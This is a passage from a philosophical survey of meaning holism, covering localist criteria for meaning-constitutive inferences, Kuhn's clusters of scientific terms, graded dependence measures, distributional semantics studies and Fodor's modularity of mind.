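The book also gives a more modest account of Quine's achievement, on which he showed only that we can't explain analyticity as what people can know without relying on experience. Boghossian (1994), in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, replies that a molecularist can accept this and look for another explanation. To refute her, Fodor and Lepore would have to show that no other explanation exists, and Boghossian finds no argument for that in the book.

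Boghossian also rejects an assumption behind the dispute, that a meaning-constitutive inference must be analytic. Suppose nobody can mean dog by "dog" unless she is prepared to infer "It's an animal" from "It's a dog". She must then treat the inference as valid, but it may not be valid. If all dogs turned out to be robots, it would lead from a truth to a falsehood. Boghossian finds the same distinction in Quine's later work. Quine thought that someone who rejected an elementary law of logic would probably mean something different by "and" or "all", because the law is so obvious that a change of meaning is the better explanation. He didn't conclude that meaning makes the law true.

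If this is right, molecularists can do without the analytic-synthetic distinction. Pacherie (1994), in *Holophobia*, similarly argues that a weaker distinction, between what a mind treats as if it were analytic and what it doesn't, is enough to avoid radical holism. Boghossian concedes that nobody has found a satisfactory way to specify which inferences fix meaning, and that perhaps nobody can. But he argues that if the project fails, it won't be because of the trouble with analyticity.

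Fodor and Lepore also object to making analyticity a matter of degree. They argue that because the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words, a person who knew all the words in a new sentence would only "sort of" understand it if inferences belonged to a word's meaning only to some degree. This may be a problem for a theory on which every inference belongs to a meaning to some degree, but it is less of a problem for a theory that merely allows borderline cases. "Bald" has many borderline cases, and people still fully understand "The king is bald."

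### Why isn't the vagueness reply enough?

Yen accepts that there could be a distinction between inferences that fix meaning and those that don't, even without a test for it, but thinks molecularists still need to give a reason to believe in it. They usually argue from examples. They say that "bachelor" would keep its meaning if people stopped inferring "frustrated" from it, but not if people stopped inferring "unmarried". They conclude that only the second inference helps to fix the word's meaning.

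According to Yen, the examples don't show this. If certain factors determine a result, the same factors always give the same result, but different factors may give it too. In Newton's second law, force is mass times acceleration, *F* = *ma*. A mass of 2 kilograms accelerating at 6 metres per second squared requires a force of 12 newtons, and so does a mass of 3 kilograms accelerating at 4. Mass helps to determine force even though the force is the same in both cases. In the same way, "bachelor" might keep its meaning when people give up the inference to "frustrated" even if that inference helps to fix the meaning.

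A molecularist would also have to show that none of the word's other inferences changed at the same time. People who stop thinking of bachelors as frustrated will probably revise what they infer about why bachelors marry or how they spend their evenings. If several inferences change together, the changes may cancel out, as the changes in mass and acceleration do. Yen concludes that a molecularist needs a principled difference in kind between inferences that fix meaning and those that don't. Without one, a molecularist who has given up atomism has no good reason to stop short of holism.

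This undermines the usual evidence for molecularism, but it doesn't make holism the default, because a holist also needs a reason to say that the inference to "frustrated" helps to fix the meaning of "bachelor". The example from physics suggests a better test. At any fixed acceleration other than zero, changing the mass changes the force. More generally, something helps to determine a result if changing it alone would make a difference in at least one situation. The colour of a student's pen doesn't help to determine her grade, because it makes no difference whatever her marks are. A molecularist has to argue that the inference to "frustrated" likewise makes no difference to the meaning of "bachelor", whatever other inferences speakers might accept. Her intuitions about one case can't establish that, so she needs a theory of what makes an inference count towards meaning. Yen names Devitt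 as a rare molecularist who has tried to provide one.

### From connected determinants to connected meanings

Even if the collapse argument succeeds and all of a word's inferences help to fix its meaning, it doesn't follow that a change in one meaning changes all the others, as the example of the mug in the study illustrated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the missing assumption in its October 2026 revision. Call the facts that fix a word's meaning its determinants. Arguments against atomism and molecularism show at most that changing one word's determinants changes those of every other word. The meanings must all change too only if the function from determinants to meanings is one-to-one, so that different determinants always produce different meanings.

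A letter grade can depend on several exam marks and still stay the same after most small changes to one of them. Suppose a student's grade depends on the average of three marks, and an average of at least 80 but below 90 earns a B. With marks of 84, 86 and 88, her average is 86. If the first mark falls to 78, her average falls to 84 and she still has a B. If it falls to 60, her average is 78 and she loses the B.

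Yen takes the comparison with grades from Henry Jackman, who also wrote the encyclopedia's article. Jackman argues that one can be a holist about what gives words their meanings and an atomist about the meanings themselves. For example, the inferences people make throughout a language might together determine that "dog" refers to dogs, while the word's meaning is just the set of dogs.

The gap weakens Fodor and Lepore's case for atomism. If many sets of inferences can give "dog" the same meaning, a vet and a child can mean the same thing by the word while disagreeing about dogs. There is then less reason to reject the claim that some inferences fix meaning.

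Not every holist can use this escape. Lepore distinguishes the view that inferential role helps to determine meaning from the stronger view that it *is* the meaning. On the stronger view, if the whole role counts, any change in the role changes the meaning. Holists who take the weaker view can allow for stable meanings, but they have to say which changes in inference alter a meaning, which is close to the question that molecularists couldn't answer.

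The collapse argument depends on its third step, and Quine's criticism of analyticity doesn't establish that step in the form the argument needs. A molecularist can therefore reject the argument, but to defend her own view she must still give a principled reason for counting some inferences and not others. She can allow borderline cases, but she must count only a few inferences, because counting nearly all of them, even for a principled reason, would leave her with something close to holism. Pataut observes that even a finite set of sentences on which a meaning depends could be too large for anyone to inspect. The few inferences she counts also must not make a word's meaning depend, through a chain of other words, on the rest of the language.

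## How could a localist pick out the inferences that count?

A localist needs a principled reason to count the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried", but not the one from "bachelor" to "frustrated", as part of the meaning of "bachelor". Lepore and Fodor doubted in 1993 that anyone could find one. They could hardly imagine what the difference was if it had nothing to do with how people come to know or accept an inference. Devitt (1995), in *A Case for Semantic Localism*, quotes their remark and looks for a criterion in people's reasons for talking about meanings.

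### Inferences that fix what a word refers to

In *Precis of Coming to Our Senses*, Devitt (1997) holds that a property of a word is a meaning only if attributing it to people helps us explain their behavior or use their beliefs to learn about the world. For instance, we can explain why a man drinks from a glass he has just filled at the tap by saying that he is thirsty and believes that water quenches thirst. And if a friend who has just come in believes that it is raining, it probably is. Devitt argues that the properties that serve these purposes are the ones that determine what the word refers to, so an inference counts only if it helps to fix reference.

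If "bachelor" refers to whatever "unmarried" and "man" both apply to, then the inferences from "bachelor" to "unmarried" and to "man" count. The inference to "frustrated" doesn't, because the word also refers to bachelors who aren't frustrated. "And" doesn't refer to things as "bachelor" does, but Devitt holds that a sentence's meaning consists of whatever determines the conditions under which it is true. The natural extension is to count the inferences that determine how "and" affects the truth of a sentence, such as the one from "p and q" to "p".

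"Unmarried" and "man" need references too, and these can't always come from inferences to more words. Devitt concludes that some words must refer at least partly through direct causal links to things in the world. A molecularist can say that chains of dependence end at those words.

Devitt also thinks that a word can have several meanings at once, and that inferences matter to only some of them. In his example, a detective called Ralph thinks that whoever murdered Smith is insane, but doesn't know that the murderer is a gangster called Big Felix. Felix's girlfriend can truly say "Ralph believes that Big Felix is insane". Her report requires only that Ralph's thought refer to Felix, however Ralph thinks of him. But to explain why Ralph isn't afraid when he meets Felix in a bar, we need to know that he thinks of the murderer only as "Smith's murderer".

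Devitt thinks localists can accept everything Quine said about evidence. If the link to "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor", "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic in the sense that it reduces to a logical truth, but it doesn't follow that anybody can know it without relying on experience. People could know it that way only if understanding "bachelor" were enough to know what it means, and if they could also know logical truths without relying on experience. Devitt rejects both assumptions. He thinks understanding a word is a skill, which people can have without knowing any facts about meaning. Logical truths may just be very central to our beliefs, as Quine thought. Evidence could therefore lead people to give up "All bachelors are unmarried". The word's meaning might change if they did, but Devitt thinks this doesn't matter, because Quine's point was that experience can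 count against any belief.

The criterion doesn't itself determine how many inferences count. Devitt argues that only a few do, because we attribute the same beliefs to very different people. Engineers and people who know nothing about machines can all believe that the wheel is an important invention, though they make very different inferences with "wheel". They have no large set of inferences in common, so he concludes that the meaning they share can't consist of one.

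Yen grants that Devitt has a principled criterion but denies that it favours molecularism over holism. Students with different exam marks can get the same grade, and an engineer and a novice could likewise share a meaning even if all their inferences helped to determine it. Yen also agrees with Joseph Levine that an explanation mentioning only a local meaning may succeed partly because of the person's other beliefs. Similarly, striking a match explains why it lit, although the match also needed oxygen.

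Devitt's argument works against holists who identify a word's meaning with its whole inferential role, but not against a holist who adopts his criterion and holds, as in the example of the mug, that all of a speaker's beliefs help to fix reference. Every inference would then count. Devitt needs a theory on which only a few inferences count, and *Coming to Our Senses* leaves most of the details of reference to his other work.

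### Inferences a thinker must find compelling

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) starts from what a person must be able to do in order to have a concept. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, sets out Peacocke's account of the concept that "and" expresses. A person has it if there is exactly one concept C for which she finds three forms of inference "primitively compelling", and finds them so because of their form:

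- from p and q, taken separately, to p C q
- from p C q to p
- from p C q to q

"Primitively" adds two requirements. First, the reason she finds the inferences compelling can't be that she derived them from something else. Second, she must be able to have the concept without treating their correctness as depending on anything else.

The three forms also determine how "and" affects the truth of a sentence, because Peacocke gives C whatever role makes them valid. The first form is valid only if "p C q" is true when p and q are both true. The second requires "p C q" to be false whenever p is false, and the third requires it to be false whenever q is false. Together, these conditions give the full truth table for "and". The inferences Peacocke selects for "and" would therefore satisfy Devitt's criterion too.

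Peacocke's approach would presumably select the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" and exclude the one from "bachelor" to "frustrated", because people who make the second inference rely on a belief about how bachelors live.

Ludwig points out that "and" is one of the easiest cases, because its truth table gives its whole meaning. He thinks the most important question about Peacocke's theory is whether many other concepts have conditions that don't presuppose the concept itself. The last requirement causes a similar difficulty for a localist, because it mentions what a person needs to do to have the concept. To apply the requirement, we would already have to know something about which inferences the concept requires.

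We can't avoid this by counting every inference that people find obvious without deriving it from anything else. It is obvious that nothing can be red and green all over, but Boghossian, in *Postscript*, denies that our grasp of the two colour concepts explains how we know it. A person could have either concept without the other, so neither can contain anything about the other. Having both concepts is just having each of them, so a person doesn't learn that the colours exclude each other merely by acquiring the second. If Boghossian is right, Dummett was wrong to say that people can understand the general colour words only together. Boghossian adds that people can't in general find out by introspection which of their dispositions belong to a concept.

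### Can a competent speaker reject "p and q, so p"?

Boghossian uses Peacocke's idea to say what it takes to mean something by a word. In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020), he defends the view that understanding some sentences and inferences requires an "underived" disposition to accept them, one that doesn't rest on other beliefs. For example, nobody fully understands "and" unless she finds it compelling to infer "Tom ate the apple" from "Tom ate the apple and the pear". Understanding "bachelor" would similarly require a disposition to infer "unmarried".

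The philosopher Timothy Williamson denies that there are any such conditions. His counterexamples are competent speakers who reject an inference for theoretical reasons. Smokrovic discusses three. One is an imaginary man called Peter, who thinks that "every" implies that there is at least one thing of the kind in question. Peter also believes that there are no foxes, so he won't accept "Every vixen is a female fox". Another is the logician Vann McGee, who argued that the rule leading from "if p then q" and "p" to "q" has exceptions, though it would be odd to say that he doesn't understand "if".

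Williamson accepts that such people may still have the disposition while holding it back, and compares them to a prisoner in handcuffs who is still disposed to hit out. But he also imagines an expert who gradually loses even the disposition to infer "p" from "p and q". She remembers what it was like to have it, expects other people to make the inference, and can explain to them why she thinks they are wrong.

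Boghossian calls this expert Vanna. At first she thinks that the inference fails in some remote field such as quantum mechanics, but she still finds it compelling when she considers it alone, so she meets his condition. Later she can't see why anyone would conclude from "Tom ate the apple and the pear" that Tom ate the apple. Boghossian doubts that she still has our concept, and he says Williamson isn't entitled to stipulate that she does. Her expertise doesn't show that she does either. Einstein knew more about simultaneity than anyone, but in his special theory of relativity "simultaneous" expresses a new concept, on which two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference. Boghossian also thinks that a genuine counterexample should work without any sophisticated theory. We should be able to describe a child who clearly understands "and" but has never found the inference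 at all plausible, and he doubts that anyone can do this.

Williamson's last reply, in *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), gives the example of a mathematics novice who gradually stops being tempted by a certain kind of mistake. The example shows that people can lose underived dispositions. It doesn't show that someone could lose a disposition of the kind Boghossian has in mind and keep the concept, because nobody needs to be tempted by a mistake to understand mathematics. Williamson and Boghossian ultimately disagree about whether Vanna still means *and* by "and" at the later stage. A localist wanted to use the criterion to work out which inferences a speaker must accept to mean *and*, but in the hard cases she has to decide what the speaker means before she can tell whether the criterion is right.

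In Paolo Casalegno's counterexample, a disability prevents a woman called Mary from making any inferences. She can still look at a scene and correctly say "The box is red and the book is blue", so she seems to know what "and" means. Boghossian doubts that she has fully mastered the word, and points out that describing scenes is itself a way of using it. He also suggests that there may be several ways of having the same concept, and that a person needs one of them but no particular one. This makes his condition easier to defend but less useful to a localist. If any one of several abilities is enough to understand "and", two people could both understand it without accepting any of the same inferences.

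In *Postscript*, Boghossian concedes that theories of this kind suit only a limited range of concepts. He finds them most plausible for logical words and perhaps for the theoretical terms of science, and rejects them for colour and moral words. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, responds to this sort of limit with a two-tier molecular theory. First-tier concepts, which are mostly perceptual, don't get their content from inference, while second-tier concepts get theirs from inferences that start from the first tier. What a person means by "knowledge", for example, depends on which described cases she would judge to be cases of knowledge. But people misjudge cases, so a defender of the theory must also specify which of their judgements to ignore.

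### The regularity behind the other uses

In *Meaning* (1998), Paul Horwich looks for the basic regularity in a word's use that explains everything else people do with it. People use "and" in contracts, recipes and proofs. A single tendency to accept "p and q" when, and only when, they accept both p and q may explain all these uses, together with what they believe and want. For "bachelor", the regularity might be that people apply the word to anyone they take to be an unmarried man. This would explain why a person who thinks that unmarried men are frustrated says that bachelors are frustrated, and stops saying so if he changes his mind about unmarried men. The inference to "frustrated" doesn't explain his other uses of the word, such as writing "bachelor" on a form.

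Yen complains that Horwich gives no principled distinction between the inferences that fix meaning and the rest. This seems too harsh, because explaining a word's other uses is a principled reason to single out an inference. A better objection is that there may be no single, small regularity that explains them. A physicist's uses of "force" seem to come from several laws together, in which case Horwich's criterion would select a large set of inferences. There may also be more than one way to choose the basic laws, just as mathematicians can build the same geometry on different axioms, and then the criterion would select no particular set.

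### A different set in each conversation

On all these proposals, the same inferences count wherever people use a word. Akeel Bilgrami drops this assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes a word's "aggregate" content, which depends on everything a speaker believes, from its "local" contents, each of which depends only on the beliefs that matter in a particular context. People have very different beliefs about sugar, but when someone offers it with coffee, all that matters is that it is sweet and has a certain colour, texture and taste. Two people can therefore mean the same thing by "sugar" in that context even if their aggregate contents differ.

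On this view, the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" would count when two people are filling in a tax form. The inference to "frustrated" could count when they are discussing why their single friends are unhappy. Even the inference to "unmarried" need not count for everyone. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, argues that when we describe how a person thinks of bachelors, we shouldn't assume he knows how his community uses "bachelor". The inference from "p and q" to "p" would presumably count in almost any conversation that uses "and".

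Disagreements are harder to handle. If two people disagree about whether sugar is bad for children, the belief that it is bad is relevant to their conversation, but only one of them has it. Their local contents would then differ, which brings back global holism's problem with disagreement. Bilgrami can avoid this by including only the beliefs they share. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, what people do during a disagreement depends partly on the beliefs they don't share, so the remaining content would be less useful for explaining their behaviour. Shared beliefs can also be false. Suppose two people believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and someone asks them to name a product that comes from only one kind of plant. On Bilgrami's view, the answer "sugar" would seem to be correct simply because of what they mean, although some sugar comes from beets.

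### The criteria compared

The last column of the table is about systems, such as language models, whose behaviour and internal workings we can study without knowing anything about their history or surroundings.

| Proposal | What selects the inferences | Same set in every context? | Could we apply it to such a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devitt | They help to fix what the word refers to | Yes for each meaning, but a word can have several | Not fully, because reference also depends on causal links to the world |
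| Peacocke | A thinker must find them primitively compelling to have the concept | Yes | In part: we could look for inferences it doesn't derive from others, but not read off which ones the concept requires |
| Boghossian | A speaker must have an underived disposition to accept them to understand the word | Yes, unless there are several routes to understanding | In part, for the same reason |
| Horwich | They belong to the regularity that explains the word's other uses | Yes | Yes in principle, if one regularity explains the others best |
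| Bilgrami | They matter in the particular conversation | No | Only if we could also tell which beliefs matter in a conversation and which ones the speakers share |

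## What would local and graded holism be?

Localists try to decide, one by one, which of a word's inferences define it. In some vocabularies this may be impossible, because people learn several words together and no single inference defines any of them. A local holist can accept this and still deny that meaning depends on the whole language, if these groups of words have boundaries. She can also allow weak dependence across those boundaries.

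### "Force", "mass" and "weight"

In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn describes how students learn the vocabulary of Newton's mechanics. They first need words for physical objects, places and times, and enough mathematics to describe how bodies move and accelerate. They can learn all of this without Newton's theory, but they need the theory to learn what Newtonians mean by "force", "mass" and "weight".

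A teacher explains the words with examples rather than definitions, showing or describing situations in which a force is acting, such as a stretched spring, and contrasting them with motion that needs no force. Such motion is hard to produce on Earth (Kuhn remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass), so most students rely on Newton's first law, that a body with no external force on it keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed. They learn to measure forces with a spring balance, which requires two more laws. A spring pulls on a weight as hard as the weight pulls on the spring, and the force grows in proportion to the stretch.

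Students can learn "mass" and "weight" in more than one way. Teachers usually introduce "mass" with Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. Students can then measure a body's mass by how much a known force accelerates it, and they learn from observation that bodies attract each other in proportion to the product of their masses. But a teacher could instead introduce "mass" with this law of gravity. Students would then measure mass by gravitational attraction and discover the second law by experiment.

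Kuhn thinks that students who had learned the words in these two ways would understand each other fully. They would apply the words to the same things and accept the same laws. They would disagree only about which law was built into the vocabulary, and this would matter only if observations conflicted with the theory. If the Moon's orbit didn't fit, for example, the first group could consider changing the law of gravity but not the second law, and the others could do the reverse. This is awkward for a localist who wants a single list of meaning-constitutive inferences for "mass", because the students can communicate without sharing such a list. They can do so because they share the whole cluster of words and laws.

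The use of one word in the cluster can't change alone. Aristotle's followers thought that a spinning flywheel needed no force and that a thrown stone did. When Newton's use of "force" replaced theirs, circular motion came to require a force and steady motion in a straight line no longer did. "Weight" changed too, coming to stand for a relation between two or more bodies. The vocabulary for describing velocities lies outside the cluster. Students can learn it without "force", but they need it to learn "force".

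This boundary may keep a new definition of "force" from changing the meaning of "time", but it doesn't stop changes in the other direction. Kuhn notes that when Einstein's physics replaced Newton's, the most significant change was in the vocabulary for space and time, and it spread from there into mechanics.

Kuhn's earlier writing sounded more like global holism. In 1962 he wrote that scientists had to shift "the whole conceptual web" of space, time, matter and force to reach Einstein's universe. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces how Kuhn came to attribute the difficulty of translating old theories to small groups of interdefined terms. One such group in eighteenth-century chemistry included "phlogiston" (the stuff burning bodies were supposed to give off), "element" and "principle". A modern chemist has to learn these words together, but most of the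 other words in the old texts cause no trouble. Kuhn said he had never meant anything stronger, but Sankey finds this far from obvious in the 1962 book.

But some clusters are large. Chemists once treated solids, liquids and gases as different kinds of substance. Kuhn says that when they began to count ice, water and steam as one substance, they had to change the examples they used to teach almost all the basic chemical kinds.

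### When can a holist ignore a connection?

When a person walks from one room to another, the gravitational field changes everywhere on Earth. Gaifman uses this example to explain how someone can think everything is connected and still study things separately. Physicists ignore the effect because they can calculate that it is tiny. A holist could ignore weak dependencies between words in the same way if she could measure them.

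Gaifman doubts that language supplies such a measure. In the holistic theories he has in mind, words are connected by the sentences that follow from a large set of axioms. These connections have no obvious strength, and two groups of words are clearly independent only when the axioms don't link them at all. He concludes that we can't usefully count the links or sort the words into clusters. In a particular conversation we can still ignore connections that make no difference. If Jill knows that Terry is a man and wants to know whether he is married, she can learn this from the word "bachelor" even if she doesn't know that only men are bachelors. But whether we can ignore that connection depends on what Jill wants to know, so it doesn't measure how closely "bachelor" and "man" are connected.

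Dummett argued in 1991 that approximations don't settle the dispute. He accepted that an accurate holistic theory of meaning would often come close, locally, to the kind of theory he wanted, much as Einstein's theory of gravity comes close to Newton's. But he wanted to know whether the central principle of holism was true, and a theory can be false even if it is accurate enough for building bridges, as Newton's is.

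Gaifman replies that observations could decide between Einstein and Newton, and asks what could decide between two theories of meaning that agree locally. He also says a reasonable holist need not assume from the start that everything is connected. Such a holist only refuses to rule out connections in advance, and the resulting theory may have clearly separate parts.

Dummett is right that a weak dependence is still a dependence. If every word depends very slightly on every other, global holism is true of the language, but local holism may be true of it too. To find out whether a language is local in any interesting sense, we have to ask how much of a word's dependence stays within its cluster.

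### Many weak links can outweigh a few strong ones

The following measure is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be how much the use of word *i* changes when we change the use of word *j* by some standard amount. The local share of *i* is the sum of *d*(*i*, *j*) over the other words in its cluster, divided by the sum over all other words in the language.

Suppose that a language has only six words, in two clusters: "force", "mass" and "weight", and "squirrel", "acorn" and "oak". Let *d* be 0.6 for two words in the same cluster and 0.02 for two words in different clusters. For "force":

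- the effects from inside the cluster add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- the effects from outside add up to 3 × 0.02 = 0.06
- the local share is 1.2 / 1.26, or about 95%

Suppose the language has 9,999 words, still in clusters of three and with links of the same strengths. The effects from outside add up to 9,996 × 0.02 = 199.92, and the local share falls to 1.2 / 201.12, or about 0.6%. Each link inside the cluster is still thirty times as strong as each link to the outside, but there are so many outside links that their combined effect is far larger.

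Simple addition may exaggerate this, because some of the effects could cancel out. If all the changes pushed the use of "force" in unrelated directions, their combined size would grow only with the square root of their number. The outside words would still have the larger combined effect, typically 0.02 × √9,996, or about 2.0, compared with 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, for the two words inside.

In a large vocabulary, the local share stays high only if most of the outside links are missing or extremely weak. If "force" had links of 0.02 to just three outside words, its local share would be 95% however many words the language had. If it had equal links to all 9,996 outside words, each link would have to be about 0.000006 to give the same share. So to show that the local share is high, we need to know how many outside links there are as well as how weak a typical one is.

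The total is more relevant to what the meaning of "force" depends on altogether than to the complaint that holism makes meanings unstable. That complaint is usually about a single change, and altering one outside word changes the use of "force" by only 0.02.

Treating dependence as a matter of degree also allows meaning to be local when chains of dependence never end, as long as the effects fade quickly enough. Suppose each word depends on three others, so that the tenth step alone brings in 59,049 words, and each link passes on a fixed fraction of any change. If the fraction is 0.2, the words at the tenth step have a combined effect of 3¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.006. If it is 0.5, the combined effect is about 58. With three links per word, the combined effect fades only if each link passes on less than a third of a change.

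### Size, separability and order

We can arrange the values of *d* in a table with a row and a column for each word. The row for "force" lists how much each other word affects "force", and its column lists how much "force" affects each of them. Local structure could show up in this table in three ways.

Size is the number of words that a given word depends on, so it is measured along that word's row. Molecularists and local holists both expect most entries in a row to be zero or close to it. If altering any of several thousand words noticeably changed the use of "force", that would count against both views. The local share can't replace this test, because anyone can raise that share to 100% by calling the whole vocabulary one cluster.

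Separability concerns the columns. Altering the words in one cluster should change little outside it. If the changes outside add up to as much as those inside, that would count against separability. This can happen even when every word depends on only a few others. If a thousand words each depended only on "time" and one neighbour, their rows would be nearly empty, but altering "time" would affect all of them.

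We determine order by comparing *d*(*i*, *j*) with *d*(*j*, *i*) for words in different clusters. Dummett's ordering requires one of the two to be close to zero, as it seems to be for "velocity" and "force". Two clusters that affected each other equally would be evidence against it, and so would three clusters that each depended on the next in a circle. Two clusters that don't affect each other at all provide no evidence about order. A local holist who isn't committed to Dummett's ordering doesn't need this property, since weak links between clusters could run both ways.

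Terms can depend on one another in a fixed order and still not be separable. The change from Newton to Einstein spread from space and time to mechanics, as we would expect if mechanics depended one-way on space and time. But that same dependence meant that the vocabulary of space and time wasn't separable from the rest of physics.

### Similar meanings and stable neighbours

Many holists instead apply degrees to how similar two meanings are. Block and Gilbert Harman have both defended this proposal, which Block describes as replacing "same or different meaning" with a gradient of similarity. Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are. He also reports David Lewis's suggestion that fitting most of a role is enough. If three inferences are closely tied to "if", a person might need to accept only two of them, so two people could mean the same by "if" and disagree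 about the third.

Brigandt (2004), in *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change*, lets the required degree of similarity depend on what we want to explain. Early Mendelian geneticists disagreed about what genes were made of. To compare them with later molecular biologists, we can ignore this disagreement and say that they shared one concept, on which genes are whatever accounts for certain patterns of inheritance. To explain why they did different experiments, we may need to say that they had several gene concepts. Brigandt thinks that people's uses of a word really form clusters, but that no rule determines in advance which clusters count as concepts, so he calls his view a moderate holism and not a localism. His clusters are groups of people who use one word in similar ways, so they could exist even if the words themselves formed no clusters.

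Distributional theories of meaning offer a way to measure similarity. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, illustrate this with a small table of how often words occur near each other. "Dog" occurs near "paws" 50 times, "cat" 48 times and "bird" never. Each word's row of counts is a vector, and two words are similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. This makes meaning holistic, because a word's vector consists entirely of its relations to other words. Grindrod and colleagues argue that large language models still rest on this idea, although the models learn their vectors in training and adjust them to the surrounding text. They set aside the objection that distributions merely reflect meanings fixed by something else.

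Fodor and Lepore objected that an earlier theory of this type requires someone to choose the dimensions. If one dimension is blueness and another is height, we need a principled way to say which properties are basic, which raises the problem with the analytic-synthetic distinction again. Grindrod and colleagues answer that their dimensions aren't meanings. In a simple model they are counts of nearby words, and in a trained model they usually have no interpretation.

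They then distinguish two kinds of instability. In absolute instability, the numbers in a word's list change. This is harmless by itself, since rotating the whole space would change the lists without changing any distance between words. In differential instability, the distances change, so a word may get new neighbours, and only this kind could make communication difficult.

To see how much of it occurs, they built a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words), then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words. The nine nearest neighbours of "know", beginning with "understand", stayed the same and in the same order, although all the similarity scores shifted slightly. All nine neighbours of "glass" changed, from words like "chandeliers" and "prisms" to words like "saucer" and "waiter", because Hemingway's story is set in a café.

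For a larger test, they trained one model on about 143 million words of Wikipedia and another on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added about 21 million words. "Can" kept the same ten neighbours, but the last two swapped places. "Atomism", which occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia, kept seven of its ten and gained "common-sense", "stoics" and "metaphysics". Some of this change may be accidental, because this kind of training starts from random numbers and gives somewhat different results each time.

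Grindrod and colleagues conclude that the remaining instability is useful because it reflects real changes in how people use words. They don't say how similar two people's meanings must be for communication to succeed. Success may come in degrees, or researchers may have to find the threshold by observing when people complain of misunderstandings. For example, a guest who says he likes peas may find out only at dinner that his host meant marrowfat peas.

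These results answer the charge of instability better than they support local holism. Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway uses it 3 times, so the new uses could hardly have moved the word. But 5 of the 7 uses of "glass" were new. Grindrod and colleagues say that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. A frequent word could therefore stay in place even if it depended on every other word in the language. A test of local holism would have to alter the use of a single word and compare the effects on its cluster with those on unrelated words that are equally common.

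Distributions supply the kind of measure that Gaifman lacked. One can draw a network in which each word is a point and the strength of each link is how often two words occur together, then use standard methods to look for clusters. But Gaifman was writing about a different kind of link, which depends on what follows from what. In the Wikipedia model, "must" is the second-nearest neighbour of "can", with a similarity of 0.89 out of 1, yet a listener would draw very different conclusions from "You must leave" and "You can leave".

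## Is a modular mind the same as molecular meaning?

Local holists divide a vocabulary into clusters of words, and some psychologists divide the mind into specialised systems for tasks such as seeing and parsing sentences. The two divisions are different, though easy to confuse. Fodor, for example, was the best-known defender of specialised systems but attacked molecularism.

### What a module can't use

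In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) distinguished two kinds of mental system. Input systems turn signals from the eyes and ears into descriptions of the world, for instance that there is a dog nearby or that someone has said a certain sentence. Central systems combine these descriptions with memory to decide what to believe and do. Fodor thought input systems are modular and central systems aren't.

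The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features of Fodor's modules, including speed, automatic operation, a narrow subject matter and dedicated brain circuits. A module needs most of these features, though only to some degree. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a system processing an input can use only that input and the information stored in the system itself. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. Someone who measures the lines will believe they are equal, but they will still look unequal to her, so her visual system doesn't seem to use her belief.

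Fodor thought that the system for parsing speech likewise uses only the sounds and a stored grammar, not the listener's other knowledge, but this is disputed. In one experiment, a cough (marked *) replaced the first sound of a word in "The *eel is on the axle". Listeners heard "wheel", but they heard "peel" when the sentence ended in "orange", which suggests that context affects what people hear.

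In central systems, by contrast, any belief can bear on any other. Fodor based this claim on Quine's account of evidence in science. A fact about plants could turn out to matter to astronomy, and how well a hypothesis is supported depends partly on how simple it makes the whole system of beliefs. An encapsulated system couldn't take all this into account, so Fodor concluded that central systems aren't modular. He also doubted that psychologists would ever understand them. Peter Carruthers, who thinks the whole mind is modular, avoids Fodor's conclusion by defining modules more loosely, so that a module may use some outside information as long as it can't use all of it.

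### Four combinations

Encapsulation concerns which information a process can use, whereas molecularism concerns which of a word's connections make it mean what it does. A visual system might identify a dog without using the belief that dogs are animals, even if nobody could have the concept of a dog without the concept of an animal. And a detective might use anything he knows to decide whether Holmes killed Sikes, even if only "cause" and "die" help determine what "kill" means.

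Fodor accepted both modules and atomism about meaning. A global holist can accept modules too. Suppose a woman's parser recognises the word "dog" and passes it to her central system, and the word's meaning is its whole inferential role there. Her parser can be fully encapsulated even though the meaning of the word depends on everything she believes.

Dummett argued for molecularism from what speakers must be able to do, and made no claim about which mental systems let them do it. His view is therefore compatible with a mind that has no modules. A woman with such a mind would bring everything she knew to every task, so the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion would look equal to her as soon as she had measured them. Her meanings could still be molecular. For example, she could mean "cause to die" by "kill" whatever else she believed about killing.

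If we give her Fodor's visual system and parser without changing what her words mean, she has both modules and molecular meanings. If we then remove the modules and suppose that all her inferences with "kill" help determine its meaning, she has neither.

Mental architecture could still affect meaning if inferences fix meaning, because it affects which inferences a person can make. Suppose nothing a man believed about squirrels could influence what he concluded about Australia, even through intermediate steps. Then no inferences would connect the two words, and even a philosopher who counts every inference as part of meaning would have to treat their meanings as separate. But this requires much more isolation than encapsulation does, because Fodor's modules pass their results to a central system, which can connect them with anything else.

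### How a local process can depend on everything

In *Holism Without Tears*, McClamrock (1989) asks whether Fodor was right to move from holism about justification to pessimism about studying thought. McClamrock accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that any belief can bear on any other. For example, someone who learns that a friend serves a brand of coffee that decent people are boycotting might trust the friend's political judgment less, and so vote differently. McClamrock holds that a mind could reason this way and still have parts that work on limited information.

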